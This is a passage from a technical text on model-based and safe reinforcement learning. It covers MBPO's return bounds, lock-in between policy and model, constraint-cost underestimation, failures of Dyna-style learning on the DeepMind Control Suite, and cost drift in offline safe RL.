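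Closed-loop data can be better even when the model class contains the true system and noise is the only source of error. In *For Model-based Control Design, Closed-loop Identification Gives Better Performance*, Hjalmarsson, Gevers and De Bruyne (1996) compared two ways of using a fixed number of measurements on a linear system: collecting them all in open loop, or using some to design a preliminary controller and collecting the rest while it runs. They proved that, for certain kinds of controller design, the second plan gives a better final controller if there are enough measurements. In two common designs, the ideal data come from running the controller that the engineer is trying to find, which is impossible without already knowing the system.

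Their result also assumes that the closed-loop data are varied enough to identify the system. The drifting-offset demonstrations are not, because the push is always the same multiple of the offset. An occasional random push would have been enough to estimate a and b separately.

### Searching for the model's errors

Ross and Bagnell's procedure finds a model's errors when the planner happens to exploit them. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) propose searching for these errors deliberately. They treat model fitting as a game in which one player searches for the policy with the largest gap between its predicted and real value, and the other changes the model to reduce that gap. If the second player uses a no-regret method, the average gap shrinks towards a level set by the best available model.

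Dann and colleagues prove that finding the worst policy is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning with a different reward. The reward is high wherever a learned critic detects a large one-step error in the model, so the policy is trained to reach transitions that the model gets wrong. The guarantee for this version still includes a coverage constant, which they try to reduce by collecting data where the critic detects errors.

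In continuous-control experiments, the method reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that mattered most for the policy. Policies trained entirely in the resulting model performed nearly as well in the real environment as the best possible ones. However, correcting the model requires real transitions from the regions where it is wrong, so collecting data carries the same risk as in DAgger.

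## How policy and model change each other in Dyna-style learning

Ross and Bagnell's iterated procedure finds a good policy in the current model before it collects more data. *Dyna-style learning* takes smaller steps: it improves the policy a little on transitions that the model generates, runs the policy briefly on the real machine, refits the model, and repeats this many times. The policy and model therefore change together, and an error in either affects how the other trains.

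### One round of MBPO

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, introduced MBPO, short for model-based policy optimization. The algorithm stores all real transitions in a *replay buffer* and keeps synthetic ones separately. One round works as follows:

1. Fit the model to the buffer. The model is an *ensemble*, meaning several neural networks trained on different random resamples of the data. Each network predicts a normal distribution over the next state and reward.
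2. Let the current policy take one step on the real machine, and add the transition to the buffer.
3. Pick many stored states at random. From each one, let the current policy act inside the model for k steps, with a randomly chosen network predicting each step. Store these synthetic rollouts.
4. Train two networks on the synthetic transitions. The *critic* estimates how much total reward will follow an action, and the *actor*, which is the policy itself, shifts towards actions that the critic rates highly.
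5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then refit the model.

The actor and critic receive 20 to 40 updates for every real step, so nearly everything the policy learns comes through the model.

Short rollouts can cover a long task if they start from stored states. A synthetic rollout from the start of a 1,000-step task would need 900 good predictions in a row to reach step 900, but a rollout can also start from a state stored at that step. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO scored as well after 300,000 real steps as the same actor-critic method without a model did after 3 million.

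### The return bound and the length of rollouts

Janner and colleagues bound how far the real return can fall below the predicted one. The bound uses the *total variation distance* between two distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. It lies between 0 and 1, and is half the sum of absolute differences that measured model error in the last section. The bound depends on two such distances:

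- ε_m is the model error, averaged over the states that the data-collecting policy visits (at whichever time step this average is largest).
- ε_π is the policy change, the largest distance in any state between the action probabilities of the new policy and those of the data-collecting one.

If the reward per step is at most r and the discount factor is γ, their Theorem 4.1 simplifies to

real return ≥ predicted return − r × (2γ × ε_m + 4 × ε_π)/(1 − γ)².

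With γ = 0.99, r = 1 and both distances at 0.001, the model error lowers the guaranteed return by 19.8 and the policy change lowers it by 40, out of a largest possible return of 100. The policy change has about twice the effect because it enters both steps of the proof, while the model error enters only the second. The first step compares the new policy's real return with the old policy's real return, and the second compares the old policy's real return with the new policy's predicted return. Like the mismatch coefficient, ε_π describes how far the new policy may move from the data.

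The same argument works for a constraint cost of at most 1 per step. In this example, a policy with no predicted violations could still have a discounted total of almost 60 real violations.

This version assumes that synthetic rollouts run for the whole task. For branched rollouts of k steps, Janner and colleagues first derive a bound in which each additional step adds ε_m + 2ε_π to the penalty and removes at most ε_π, up to a common factor. The penalty is therefore smallest at k = 0, which means not using the model at all. This result comes from a pessimistic assumption about how much the model's error grows when the policy changes. They tested this assumption by fitting a model to one policy's data, continuing to train the policy, and measuring the model's error on each later policy. The error grew as the policy changed, but more slowly when the model was trained on more data.

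They therefore replaced the assumption with ε′, the model's error on the *current* policy's states. The penalty becomes

2r × [γ^k × ε_π/(1 − γ)² + k × ε′/(1 − γ)].

The first term arises because the rollouts start in an older policy's states, and it shrinks as they get longer. The second is the accumulated model error. Adding a step to a rollout of k steps reduces the total only if ε′ is below γ^k × ε_π. If ε_π = 0.01 and ε′ = 0.009, the best length is 11 steps. It drops back to zero if ε′ rises to 0.011, and reaches 69 only if ε′ falls to 0.005. Even for the 11-step rollouts, the penalty is about 199, twice the largest possible return, so the formula can guide a design but doesn't guarantee anything about the policy.

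On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule raised the rollout length k from 1 to 15 during training. Keeping k at 1 preserved much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but policies trained on them did worse. At 500 steps, the predictions were too inaccurate to be useful.

### A buffer full of old policies

MBPO fits its model to everything in the buffer but uses it only with the current policy. Suppose the buffer holds 99,000 transitions from earlier policies and 1,000 that the current policy has just recorded in new states. A model with an average error of 0.002 on the buffer could have an error of 0.2 in the new states and none elsewhere. Most synthetic rollouts would also start in states that the current policy no longer visits.

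*Live in the Moment* (Wang, Wongkamjan et al., 2023) measured this effect in MBPO by comparing the model's error on data from all policies so far with its error on 1,000 fresh transitions from the current policy. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, the error was clearly higher on the current policy's data. Training the model to convergence on the whole buffer barely reduced its error on new data, so stopping training too early did not cause the gap.

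Their remedy, PDML (policy-adapted dynamics model learning), keeps every past policy and estimates the average distance between its action probabilities and the current policy's over the stored states. It then samples training data from each past policy in inverse proportion to this distance, and gives the current policy at least as much weight as any other. If three past policies are at distances of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, they might supply 8%, 15% and 38% of the training data, and the current policy another 38%. The same weights determine where synthetic rollouts start.

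Wang and colleagues also tried giving older data less weight. For each task, the table shows the return with the best of four decay rates.

| Task | MBPO | Weight by age | PDML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,126 | 3,383 | 3,641 |
| Walker2d | 4,366 | 4,643 | 5,304 |
| Humanoid | 4,148 | 5,198 | 5,885 |

PDML also lowered the model's error on the current policy in the three tasks where this was measured. On Humanoid, it added about an hour to a training time of 71 hours. On Ant, it was only competitive with earlier methods.

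The drawback is that the model trains less on states that a better policy might need to visit. Ross and Bagnell prevent this problem by keeping the share of exploration data constant. Wang and colleagues warn that PDML may do poorly on tasks that require exploration.

### When the loop repairs itself and when it locks in

Training pushes the policy towards actions whose results the model overestimates. On Hopper, Janner and colleagues found little sign of this, which they attribute to the short rollouts. The trained policy's predicted and real returns were closely correlated, and in their other tasks the model tended to underestimate real returns. However, a model can predict the total return well and still be wrong about rare constraint violations that hardly affect it.

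When the model is too optimistic, running the policy can correct it. For example, a warehouse robot may have a choice between a long route and a shortcut. If the model wrongly predicts that the shortcut is clear, the policy takes it, the robot gets stuck, and the transitions showing that the shortcut is blocked are added to the buffer. If the model wrongly predicts that the shortcut is blocked, the robot never goes there, so no new transition contradicts the prediction, and further fitting and training leave the model and policy unchanged.

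Optimistic errors therefore tend to disappear, while pessimistic ones can last indefinitely. But an optimistic error disappears only if the robot encounters it, the new transitions carry enough weight in the buffer, and the model can fit both the new and old transitions. A mistake that leads to a violation once in 10,000 steps has only about a 10% chance of showing up in 1,000 real steps. When the error concerns a constraint, the robot has to violate that constraint to collect the transition that corrects the model.

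A policy that performs badly can also keep the model poor. A walking robot that always falls after a few steps fills the buffer with falls, so its model has little data on steady walking and is of little help in finding a steady gait.

Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formal description of lock-in. They treat the loop as a game in which one player chooses the policy with the highest return in the model, and the other chooses the model with the lowest error on that policy's data. At an equilibrium, neither can do better by changing alone. The policy's real return then falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

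planning error + √(fitting error)/(1 − γ)² + D/(1 − γ),

where D is the total variation distance between the states and actions the best policy would visit in reality and those it would visit in the model.

If the robot is stuck taking the long route, the planning error is zero because that route is the best one in the model, and the fitting error is zero because the model predicts the route perfectly. But D is large, since the model predicts that a robot taking the shortcut would stop at the entrance. More data from the long route can't reduce D. Rajeswaran and colleagues suggest a wider range of starting states, which here could mean occasionally starting the robot inside the shortcut.

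### Giving the policy and the model different speeds

In the same study, Rajeswaran and colleagues compared four ways of pacing the two players on four simulated robot tasks.

| Schedule | Policy update | Model update | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent ascent | Small step | Small step | Learned very slowly |
| Best response | Full optimisation | Full fit to latest data | No consistent progress |
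| PAL (policy as leader) | Small step | Full fit to latest data | Steady, and fastest |
| MAL (model as leader) | Full optimisation | Gradual, keeping all earlier data | Steady |

Best response fails because a large change in the policy takes it to states the model has not been fitted to, and a large change in the model can then move the policy to different states. Updating either one more slowly is enough to prevent this. On standard locomotion benchmarks, PAL needed about half as much real data as MBPO.

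Whether the policy or the model should change more slowly depends on what else might change. When the experimenters changed the length of a robot arm's forearm during training, PAL recovered faster because it had discarded the outdated data. When they moved the arm's targets instead, MAL recovered faster because its model was accurate over a wider area. Ross and Bagnell's procedure, which keeps all its data, is a MAL method.

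The timing of refits also matters. MBPO refits after a fixed number of real steps, however much the policy has changed. An engineer could instead refit whenever ε_π reaches a threshold. But keeping the policy-change term of Theorem 4.1 below 10 for γ = 0.99 would require collecting new data and refitting each time ε_π reached 0.00025, which is impractical. A usable threshold would have to come from measuring how quickly the model's error grows as the policy changes. Refitting on the old buffer would not be enough, as the test with the fully converged model showed.

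### Stopping rollouts where the model is uncertain

With a fixed rollout length, rollouts run equally long in familiar and unfamiliar states. *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner, 2021) presents CMBPO, a method that adds up how much the ensemble's predictions differ at each step and stops the rollout when the sum reaches a limit. CMBPO also trains the policy on a larger share of real transitions when the average disagreement is high, and starts more rollouts from states visited by policies similar to the current one.

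They compared this with fixed schedules that raised the rollout length from 3 to 15 steps or from 5 to 25. Under these schedules, the critic's estimates often deteriorated, sometimes permanently. The benefit of adjusting the share of real data was less clear. Very short rollouts are also risky, because the critic has to estimate everything after the last predicted step, and errors in these estimates can reinforce each other.

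Disagreement can miss errors that all the networks share, which is also a weakness of EnsembleDAgger. Stopping early can also preserve lock-in, since the policy gets little practice in unfamiliar states. Rajeswaran and colleagues point out that some algorithms do the opposite and reward the policy for visiting states where the networks disagree. This collects corrective data but risks violations, as does Dann and colleagues' search for model errors.

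### Adding a constraint cost

To handle a constraint, engineers add its cost to the loop and use a second critic to estimate the total future cost. Many methods then train the policy to maximise reward minus β times the cost. The factor β, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, rises while the cost is above its limit and falls while the cost is below it.

If β is adjusted using the imagined cost instead of the real cost, it can stop rising too early. Suppose the model predicts only two thirds of the real cost and the budget is 25. β then stops rising when the imagined cost reaches 25, although the real cost is 37.5. The review *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) makes the general point that meeting a cost condition inside a model doesn't prove that the model predicted the real cost correctly.

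Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, measured the difference between imagined and real cost. Their method, CA-MAMBA, trains teams of agents on imagined rollouts that assign costs to 14 steps, and it sets β from the real cost. In one task, two agents jointly control HalfCheetah, and each step above a speed limit costs 1. In another, eight soldiers fight eight others in the game StarCraft, and each soldier lost costs 1. Late in training, the imagined cost was lower than the real cost in 17 of 18 runs. With the standard version of CA-MAMBA, it was 33% too low in the StarCraft battle and 35% too low on HalfCheetah with a budget of 25 per 1,000-step episode.

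The clearest budget violation occurred in HalfCheetah, with a budget of 5 and a penalty weight that started at 1. Over three runs, the imagined cost, scaled to a full episode, averaged 1.1, while the real cost averaged 5.2. The reported spread implies that one run accounted for nearly all of the real cost, with at least 14 per episode, almost three times the budget. The imagined cost stayed below 4 in every run.

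To explain such gaps, Shmueli and Shperberg prove that

real cost − imagined cost = sum over t of γ^t × (c_t + γ × v_t).

Here c_t is the error in the predicted cost of step t, and v_t is the amount by which the model underestimates the remaining cost because it predicts the wrong next state. Both are averages over the states that the real system visits. In the StarCraft battle, the cost predictor's average error was only 0.0003 per step, against a real cost of 0.083. The model's errors were mainly in predicting the next state, which made its estimate of the remaining cost too low by about 0.06. An engineer who tested only the cost predictor on recorded transitions would have found almost nothing wrong.

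### Safety margins and penalties for uncertainty

Planning with a stricter budget works only if the designer can bound the gap. For 14 steps with γ = 0.99 and a cost of at most 1 per step, the margin that Shmueli and Shperberg derive is 13.1 times the cost error plus 83.2 times the transition error. Once the transition error exceeds 0.16, the margin is larger than any possible gap. From their logs, they could establish only that each agent's transition error on HalfCheetah was at most about 0.73, so they could not compute a useful margin.

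Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the predicted cost of each action instead. If the penalty always covers the effect of the model's error, any policy that stays within budget in the model also does so in reality. For S states and A actions, this holds with probability 1 − δ if the penalty is γ times the largest possible future cost times

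√(S/(8n) × ln(4SA/δ)),

where n is how often the data contain that action in that state.

The guarantee is extremely conservative. With 100 states, 4 actions, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, an action recorded 10,000 times still has a penalty of about 11 per step, although a real violation counts as only 1. Reducing the penalty to 0.01 would require recording the action about 13 billion times. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no policy that satisfies such a strict constraint.

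Their practical method, CAP, therefore uses a penalty of κ/√n when there are few enough states to count, and a measure of the model's uncertainty otherwise. After each real episode, it changes κ in proportion to the real cost minus the budget. When the policy is within budget, κ falls and the policy can try less familiar actions, which makes lock-in less likely. But κ rises only after an episode goes over budget, so the adaptive version loses the guarantee against violations during training. In their experiments, CAP had fewer violations than earlier methods.

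### Finding the right price

CA-MAMBA also uses real costs to correct the model's optimism, with mixed results. On HalfCheetah with a budget of 25, the average real cost was 16.6 when the penalty weight was based on real costs and 87 when it was based on imagined costs, though the imagined-cost results varied widely between runs. With a budget of 5, both versions exceeded the budget on average, at 18.2 and 29.1, and the penalty weight based on real costs rose too slowly. Making its update steps ten times larger lowered the cost to 4.6 but reduced the reward by 25%.

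Setting the cost penalty β too high too early can increase the cost. In the StarCraft battle, the cost also counts the team's surviving soldiers if the episode ends with enemies alive. With β fixed at 1, the team won 97% of its battles and had an average cost of 1.75. With β fixed at 5, it learned to avoid fighting, won no battles, and incurred the full cost of 8. A rule that reacted strongly whenever the cost exceeded its limit pushed β above 8 within 600 real steps, before the model had learned the task, with the same result. This looks like lock-in, since a team that never fights collects no data on how to win at low cost.

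Increasing the penalty weight β does not help if the model fails to detect a danger at all. Shmueli and Shperberg construct a one-step example in which the cost predictor misses an unsafe action. The policy keeps choosing that action while β grows without limit, because the predicted cost does not favour a safer one.

### Violations over the course of training

The final cost may not reflect what happened earlier. The table shows CA-MAMBA's average real cost per episode with a budget of 25, on HalfCheetah and on an Ant robot controlled by two agents.

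| Real steps | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.0 | 30.1 |
| 500,000 | 6.8 | 5.4 |
| 700,000 | 53.1 | 22.3 |
| 800,000 | 82.9 | 37.6 |
| 900,000 | 32.7 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 17.4 | 16.6 |

At first, Ant was too slow to break the speed limit, so β stayed at zero. Once the policy became fast enough, its cost rose to more than three times the budget before β increased enough to bring it down. The first and last rows both show Ant within its limit, so checking only those rows would miss the violation.

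These are real costs, and the gap between imagined and real cost could change differently during training. Shmueli and Shperberg tracked the cost predictor throughout training, and its average error never exceeded 0.004 per step on these robots. But they measured the full gap only over the last tenth of each run. MBPO's bound suggests that the gap can widen when the policy changes quickly and narrow again once the model has fitted the new data, but Shmueli and Shperberg's measurements can't confirm this.

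Learning quickly can still reduce the total number of violations. CMBPO stayed within its limits slightly less consistently than three model-free constrained methods, but it needed far fewer real steps. Each method had accumulated the following costs by the time it found a good policy within the limit:

| Task | CMBPO | Methods without a model |
|---|---|---|
| AntSafe (keep away from walls) | 18,000 | 385,000 to 527,000 |
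| HalfCheetahSafe (keep away from a moving object) | 58,000 | 100,000 to 515,000 |
| AntCircle (stay in a corridor) | 107,000 | 1,548,000 to 2,395,000 |

CMBPO's figures come from four runs per task and the others from two. CMBPO's theory helps explain why it can stay near the limit despite an imperfect model. The method starts from the current policy's real cost and uses the model only to predict how changing the policy will alter that cost. The error term shrinks to zero as the policy change does, whereas the model error in MBPO's bound remains even if the policy stays the same. CMBPO's main weakness was its poor performance in preliminary tests on Safety Gym, a set of navigation tasks, which Zanger and colleagues attribute partly to the robot's incomplete view of its surroundings.

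CA-MAMBA's fast learning came with more constraint violations early in training. In the first million steps on Ant, its episodes exceeded the cost budget by a combined total of about 14,500. MACPO, a constrained model-free method, had almost no excess in that period, mainly because its robot had barely learned to move. MACPO eventually accumulated four times CA-MAMBA's total cost, but it took ten times as many steps and still earned less than half the reward.

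## What experiments show about failures of Dyna-style learning

MBPO adds synthetic transitions from a learned model to a model-free algorithm called soft actor-critic (SAC), so comparing the two shows whether the model helps. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) compares them on two popular sets of simulated robot tasks, OpenAI Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite. Both use the same physics engine and include similar walking and hopping robots.

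MBPO matched or beat SAC on six Gym tasks. With the same settings, its results on fifteen Control Suite tasks ranged from matching SAC to learning nothing. On six of those fifteen tasks, MBPO never did better than a randomly initialised policy, although SAC began to improve at once.

All the synthetic rollouts were one step long, so errors could not build up within a rollout. In Gym, this version did as well as the original with longer rollouts.

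MBPO had about a thousand citations by late 2024, but Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found only two earlier studies that had tried it on the Control Suite. One of them, *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024), reported that MBPO earned no reward on the suite's hopping task. In Gym, an episode ends when the robot falls. In the Control Suite, it runs for its full length, and a fallen hopper earns nothing until it gets up. MBPO also struggled in Gym when the early ending was removed, but SAC and ALM, another Dyna-style method, coped. ALM still failed in the Control Suite, so the lack of an early ending can't be the whole explanation.

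ALM differs from MBPO in many ways, such as predicting a compressed representation of the state and using synthetic data to train only the actor. Yet on the same six tasks, it also learned nothing with synthetic data and did well without it. The problem doesn't affect every Dyna-style method, since DreamerV3 performs very well in the Control Suite.

### Testing the suspected causes

**Model error.** Barkley and Fridovich-Keil measured the size of each prediction error as a percentage of the size of the correct answer, treating the next state and the reward as one list of numbers. The error settled well below 25% on all six Gym tasks. On the six failed tasks, it settled above 100% for the hopping robot and above 25% for the others.

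They measured this on the replay buffer because fresh runs of the current policy would have taken more computation. Wang and colleagues found that MBPO's model can be less accurate on the states the current policy visits, so these figures may understate the error that affected training. However, the model was trained on this buffer, so an error above 100% there means that it failed to fit its own training data, which distribution shift cannot explain.

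The measure can also hide errors in the reward. If the next state has a size of 50 and the reward is 0.8, a model that predicts the state perfectly and the reward as zero has an error of only 1.6%.

MBPO normally trains its actor and critic on 95% synthetic data. Lowering this share raised the final return on both tasks tested, hopper-stand and humanoid-stand. On humanoid-stand, even a small share of synthetic data severely hurt performance.

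On the same two tasks, tuning network sizes, learning rates, refitting intervals and other settings across 441 training runs produced no consistent improvement, even when the model's error fell. One hopper-stand run briefly reached a return of 93 before collapsing, whereas SAC averaged 300 after the same 50,000 steps. The search did not vary what the model predicts or how its targets are scaled, which turned out to matter.

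The experimenters then replaced the learned model with a perfect one, the simulator itself, restarted from stored states. MBPO could now improve on tasks where it had failed completely, so model error was at least part of the cause. But on four of the six tasks in this test, it still didn't learn faster than SAC.

This was unexpected. Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues had left Dyna-style methods out of a similar experiment in *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (2024) because they thought a perfect model would obviously help such methods. A perfect model helped only slightly in the methods they did test, which use a model to improve the value estimates behind each update.

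One possible reason for MBPO's disappointing result is how often it trains. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil describe MBPO as making 20 updates per real step and SAC as making one, though their table of settings lists 20 for both. If the description is right, MBPO and SAC differ in both update frequency and use of synthetic data, so the test that varied only the synthetic share is clearer evidence that synthetic data hurts performance.

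**Critic divergence.** Rewards in the Control Suite lie between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.99 the total discounted reward from any state lies between 0 and 100. MBPO's critic sometimes estimated it at around −100 million, and in other runs predicted almost no reward. On the tasks with a four-legged robot, it overestimated the reward. The extreme underestimates became much milder with the perfect model, which suggests that the learned model was their main source. Layer normalisation, a standard way to stop a network's outputs from growing without limit, reduced the divergence, but MBPO still did not consistently beat SAC.

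**Loss of plasticity.** Neural networks can lose their ability to learn after long training on changing data. Resetting the dynamics model every 20,000 steps made no difference. Resetting the actor and critic at the same interval let MBPO overtake ordinary SAC on both four-legged tasks and improve somewhat on humanoid-walk, but on the other failed tasks it still did no better than random. Resets also helped SAC, and when both methods used them, SAC did much better than MBPO on most tasks.

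Barkley and Fridovich-Keil closed much of the gap between the two benchmarks in a follow-up study, after first concluding that the gap was fundamental and that existing techniques could not close it.

### A fault in how the model learns rewards

*A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) examines MBPO's model using data that MBPO's policy did not collect. The researchers trained SAC on humanoid-stand, kept the recordings of its most consistently successful agent, and gradually fed them to the model as if they were arriving during training. The recordings contained plenty of rewarded behaviour, but the model still predicted rewards close to zero.

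They traced this to the scale of the model's targets. Each network predicts the change in every state coordinate and the reward together. MBPO rescales the network's inputs to a common range but not these outputs. To see why that matters, suppose a joint's velocity can change by 20 in one step, while the reward is at most 1. Under a squared-error loss, getting the velocity change wrong by 10% costs 4, but getting the reward completely wrong costs at most 1. The network can therefore reduce its loss more by improving the velocity. (MBPO's actual loss also divides each error by a predicted variance. This should soften the imbalance, but it evidently wasn't enough.)

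The false rewards then dominate the critic's training. If the real reward for standing is 0.8 and the model predicts 0, a batch with 95% synthetic data has an average reward of 0.04. A critic fitted to that average would value steady standing at 4 instead of 80.

Rescaling every target to the same spread brought the reward error close to zero. The critic's estimates rose, and MBPO beat a random policy on humanoid-stand for the first time, though it still did worse than SAC.

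The remaining problem was in the state predictions. The variance that MBPO's networks predicted was much larger on humanoid-stand than on Gym's Walker2d. Like many dynamics models, these networks predict the difference between the next state and the current one, which usually makes learning easier because most coordinates change little in a single step. On humanoid-stand, however, predicting the next state directly gave a much lower variance.

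Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested both changes on the seven Control Suite tasks where, by their count, MBPO had failed completely. (The first study counts six such tasks, and neither study explains the difference.)

| What the model predicts | Original target scales | Rescaled targets |
|---|---|---|
| Change in state | Near random (standard MBPO) | Slightly better, but still low |
| Next state | Near random | Strong on five of seven tasks |

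With both changes, MBPO beat SAC on the three humanoid and two four-legged tasks, and it did as well as before on the six Gym tasks. Oddly, MBPO beat SAC more often with a repaired but imperfect model than it had with a perfect one. The choice of tasks may explain this, since the perfect-model test also included some on which standard MBPO had already shown promise.

MBPO still failed on the two hopper tasks after the repair. The hopper's observations include a contact sensor whose reading jumps when the foot touches the ground, and the model's single normal distribution represents such jumps poorly. Without the sensor, the repaired MBPO matched SAC on hopper-stand but not on hopper-hop.

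### Why filtering by uncertainty did not help

Two methods based on MBPO try to keep bad synthetic data out of training by measuring how much the ensemble's networks disagree. M2AC keeps the least uncertain part of each batch (half in this test) and lowers the predicted rewards in proportion to the uncertainty. MACURA rejects every transition whose uncertainty exceeds an adaptive threshold, so it can discard a whole batch.

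On humanoid-stand, both methods stayed near the level of a random policy. With the two changes to the model, both learned. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil did not tune either method exhaustively and tried only this task, so the result doesn't show that such filters are useless on other tasks.

The failure probably happens because all the networks train on the same badly scaled targets. They can then all predict a reward near zero, and the filters select for such agreement. MACURA's measure compares only the predicted next states, so it would not detect a false reward. M2AC's penalty can only lower the predicted reward, which was already too low here.

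### What started the failure and what kept it going

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil argue that the false low rewards also narrowed the real data. A critic that predicts almost no return from any action provides little signal for changing the policy. SAC's usual balance between trying new actions and repeating good ones breaks down, and the robot keeps recording the same poor attempts. This is the same kind of lock-in as in the example of the warehouse robot and its shortcut. They did not measure how varied the data were, so this part of the explanation remains untested.

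The feedback loop between policy and model carried the error into the policy and probably sustained it, but didn't start it. The model predicted falsely low rewards even from a successful agent's recordings, which MBPO's policy had not helped collect. Better exploration alone would therefore probably not have solved the problem.

The same loop can also repair errors. In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained DreamerV3 agents on 31 tasks. An "active" agent collected its own data, while a "passive" one learned from the active agent's complete data and never acted during training. The passive agents often did worse. In a simple maze, the passive agent failed to reach the goal, and its path ran through places with much less data, with a median of 54.5 recorded visits compared with 650 along the active agent's path.

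Letting passive agents collect 10% of their data themselves restored performance on most tasks. When they collected data only if the model's error on their own runs was unusually high, the average share of self-collected data fell to under 6%. Correcting the model is not always enough. In another test, an agent that couldn't collect data used an exact copy of the active agent's model throughout training and still did much worse than the active agent on some tasks.

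MBPO collected its own data all along, and that didn't save it, because its model could not fit the rewards.

Synthetic data can also help on the Control Suite, despite the failures there. *MAD-TD* (Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues, 2024) stabilised learning on the suite's hardest tasks, which involve simulated dogs and humanoids, by replacing 5% of the critic's training data with predictions from a learned model. Without the synthetic data, the critic was much less accurate about the current policy's actions than about held-out data from the buffer. Adding them closed this gap. The benefit disappeared when the model simulated random actions instead of the policy's own, and it shrank with smaller models. Even a small share of MBPO's synthetic data did severe damage on humanoid-stand, so the quality of the model probably explains much of the difference between MBPO and MAD-TD.

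In MBPO's complete failures, the policy never improved, whereas researchers usually expect this loop to fail because an improving policy exploits the model's mistakes. *Rollback* (2026), a method for training robot policies inside a learned model, keeps updating the model to prevent the policy from exploiting mistakes such as a block that stays upright when it should topple.

### The same fault in a constraint cost

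Barkley and Fridovich-Keil didn't measure constraint violations in either study, so their results don't show whether the failed policies were unsafe. For example, a policy that never learns to stand might stay under a speed limit but fall constantly.

The scaling fault could still affect a constraint cost. Such a cost is often 0 or 1, and mostly 0, so a model that predicts it alongside large state coordinates, without rescaling, might learn to predict 0 everywhere. Whereas underpredicting a reward discourages useful behaviour, this error would make dangerous behaviour look safe, and the policy would then break the constraint on the real machine. Recording those violations would not correct the model until it could fit them. The failure isn't inevitable, as the cost predictor that Shmueli and Shperberg tested in StarCraft was accurate.

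Reducing cost underestimation seems to help agents satisfy constraints. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) presents MICE, which adds a cost based on a memory of past experience. In simulated navigation among hazards, MICE's cost estimates were less biased and it satisfied the constraint better. Replacing the memory-based cost with a fixed amount worked less well, and a fixed amount of 5 led to more violations than 3.

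## Constraint violations after learning from a fixed dataset

In Dyna-style learning, when a policy breaks a constraint on the real machine, the resulting data can at least help correct the model. *Offline safe reinforcement learning* does not allow this correction during training, because the engineer has only a fixed log of states, actions, rewards and constraint costs. The engineer must use this log to train a policy that earns as much reward as possible within a cost budget. The policy first acts in the real environment when the engineer deploys it.

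Learning from a fixed dataset is attractive because nobody has to experiment on a dangerous system. For example, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, train on records of ship movements in the Singapore Strait, a crowded waterway where trial and error would be too dangerous.

### Three ways to go over budget

Most methods train a critic by *bootstrapping*. The critic's estimate for a state and action is the immediate reward or cost plus its discounted estimate for the next state and the action the new policy would take there. If the dataset lacks that action, no data can correct the estimate for it. Training then pulls the policy towards actions whose rewards are overestimated or whose costs are underestimated. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) note in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the estimates often grow without limit while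 the policy's real performance collapses.

A policy can also drift into states the log lacks, even if it chooses only actions that are common in the log. For example, some recorded drivers may edge right from the left of the lane and others from the centre, but a policy that always edges right will leave the road.

**Misjudged cost.** A cost critic can be wrong even about states and actions that the log contains. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) points out that small biases rarely matter when reward is the only goal, but they can matter when cost has to stay within a budget. If the budget is 10 and a policy really costs 12, a critic that is 20% too low will put the policy within budget. A critic that is too high makes the policy overly cautious. CPQ, one of the methods tested, had both problems. In two tasks where a simulated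 car has to press buttons, its cost was about 10 and 13 times the limit, while in a driving simulator it used about 5% of the limit and earned almost no reward. Most methods also had higher costs when they learned from less data, and some got much worse when the experimenters relabelled a few high-cost runs as low-cost and high-reward.

### Small changes in each state add up

Methods usually guard against unfamiliar actions by limiting how far the new policy may differ from the *logging policy*, which produced the data. The standard measure is the *KL divergence* in each state, the average of log(new probability/old probability) over the actions the new policy takes. Keeping this divergence small in every state doesn't prevent the states the policy visits from drifting away from those in the data.

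Suppose a robot moves one position left or right at each step, and in the log it chose each direction with probability 0.5. The new policy moves right with probability 0.6, perhaps because the reward is slightly higher there. The divergence is only 0.02 in every state, and both actions are common in the data. After 400 steps, the logged runs are centred on position 0 with a standard deviation of 20, but the new policy's runs are centred on 80. If the robot must stay at or below position 60, the logging policy violates the constraint at step 400 about 0.1% of the time, and the new policy does so more than 80% of the time.

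A log of 1,000 such runs would probably contain none that reached 80, so the new policy's mismatch coefficient is very large. The divergence between whole runs is the divergence per step times the number of steps, here about 8. If something pulled the robot back towards 0, the same small change would move it only slightly, so the effect of a per-state limit depends on the dynamics.

Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, prove a bound that shows the same dependence on the horizon. If the divergence is at most ε in every state, in both directions, then

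cost of new policy ≤ cost of logging policy + (c + γA) × √(2ε)/(1 − γ)²,

where c is the largest cost of one step and A measures how much worse the logging policy's actions can look when the new policy takes over afterwards. With γ = 0.99, c = 1 and A = 0, a divergence of 0.02 allows an increase of 2,000, although the total cost can't exceed 100. Limiting the increase to 10 would require a divergence of at most 0.0000005, which leaves almost no room to improve on the log. Guo and colleagues read the result as a guarantee that the new policy is at least as safe as the logging policy, but the bound supports this only when ε is close to zero.

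### Defences against unfamiliar actions

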